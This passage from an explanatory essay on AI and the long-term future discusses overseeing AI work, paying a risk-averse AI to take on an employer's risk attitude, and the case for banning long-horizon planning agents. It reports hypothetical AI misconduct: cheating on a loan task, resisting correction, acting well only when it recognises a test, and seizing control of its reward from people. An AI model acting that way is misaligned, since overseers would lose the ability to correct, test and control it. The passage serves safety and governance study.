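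Overseers may also struggle to judge work they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a team of researchers or a prediction market, but this brings back some of the risk. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the cheating.

People must also stay able to take over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that switching off a system may be unsafe if it has been constantly acting to keep a company or a country stable. It suggests regular drills in which a fallback takes control. For long-term stewardship, that would mean keeping people who can plan a forest or a power grid without the system.

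### Paying an AI to adopt someone else's attitude to risk

A risk-averse AI might still be too cautious with other people's projects. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an employer can design the AI's pay to correct this. Hedge funds do something similar when they use bonuses to encourage traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's money.

Suppose the AI must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 3,000 and saving nobody. Its employer wants the highest expected number of lives. If the employer pays 10 cents a life, the certain option is worth 0.63 to the AI and the toss 0.48, so it takes the certain option. To make the AI's utility rise in proportion to the number of lives x, the employer can instead pay

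−100 × ln(1 − x/4,000) dollars

The AI then gets about $29 for saving 1,000 people and $139 for saving 3,000. Its expected utility is 0.25 for the certain option and 0.375 for the toss, so it chooses the toss, as the employer wanted.

This method has trouble with very large numbers. Because the AI's utility can't exceed 1, the employer has to scale the values of all possible outcomes to fit within that limit. If the largest possible future has 10¹⁶ lives, the pay for saving all eight billion people alive today is less than a hundredth of a cent. The AI would have almost no reason to save them if it could steal even one dollar instead. The employer could use a smaller range, but that would put a bound on the value of future populations.

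When results come late, the employer also can't tell at first whether the AI did good work. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment until someone can judge it. If the AI discounts payments at 10 per cent a year, a payment worth $394 today must rise to about $633 after five years and about $5.4 million after a century. Over a century, the AI must also believe that somebody will still be there to pay. The employer could instead judge the work now, using audits or a debate between AI systems, but the AI's pay would then depend on what people today can foresee.

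### AI with long-term aims and the case for restricting it

Some of these difficulties would disappear if an AI system itself cared about the distant future. It could look for the leak in 2140 without anyone asking, and it could object when its employers neglected later generations. It might also find good long-term strategies that no overseer would have approved. Companies that use short-sighted systems could lose business to competitors that don't, which makes a voluntary limit hard to maintain.

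Training AI to do useful work may also give it long-term aims, even if developers don't want this. Thornley and MacAskill point out that running a business or making scientific discoveries seems to require understanding the world and caring about more than the immediate future. A system with wrong goals needs the same two things to deceive its developers during training. Risk aversion can work as a safeguard even if the system has long-term goals, which is a reason to prefer it to short-sightedness.

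But the same far-sightedness makes mistakes about a system's goals more dangerous. An agent that cares about the next thousand years, but is slightly wrong about what would make them good, has more reason than a short-sighted agent to stop people from correcting it, because it would expect the correction to make those years worse. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods to maximise its reward would have an incentive to take control of that reward from people. They doubt that testing could establish its safety, because the agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources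 needed to build them.

Such a law would need to define a long horizon. The server example suggests that no fixed number of days would suit every agent, since a ten-day window was enough for unlimited expansion when the number of servers could grow by 12 per cent a day. Regulators would also have to check more than the horizon set in the training code, because a system can acquire long-term aims that its training never specified.

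Restricting long-term planning agents would harm future people if it delayed discoveries that would help them. But people who give later generations full weight have the strongest reason to accept a delay, because for them even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long wait, as it is with space settlement. Governments could lift a ban on these agents once researchers knew how to build them safely, but people might never regain control from an agent that had already taken it.
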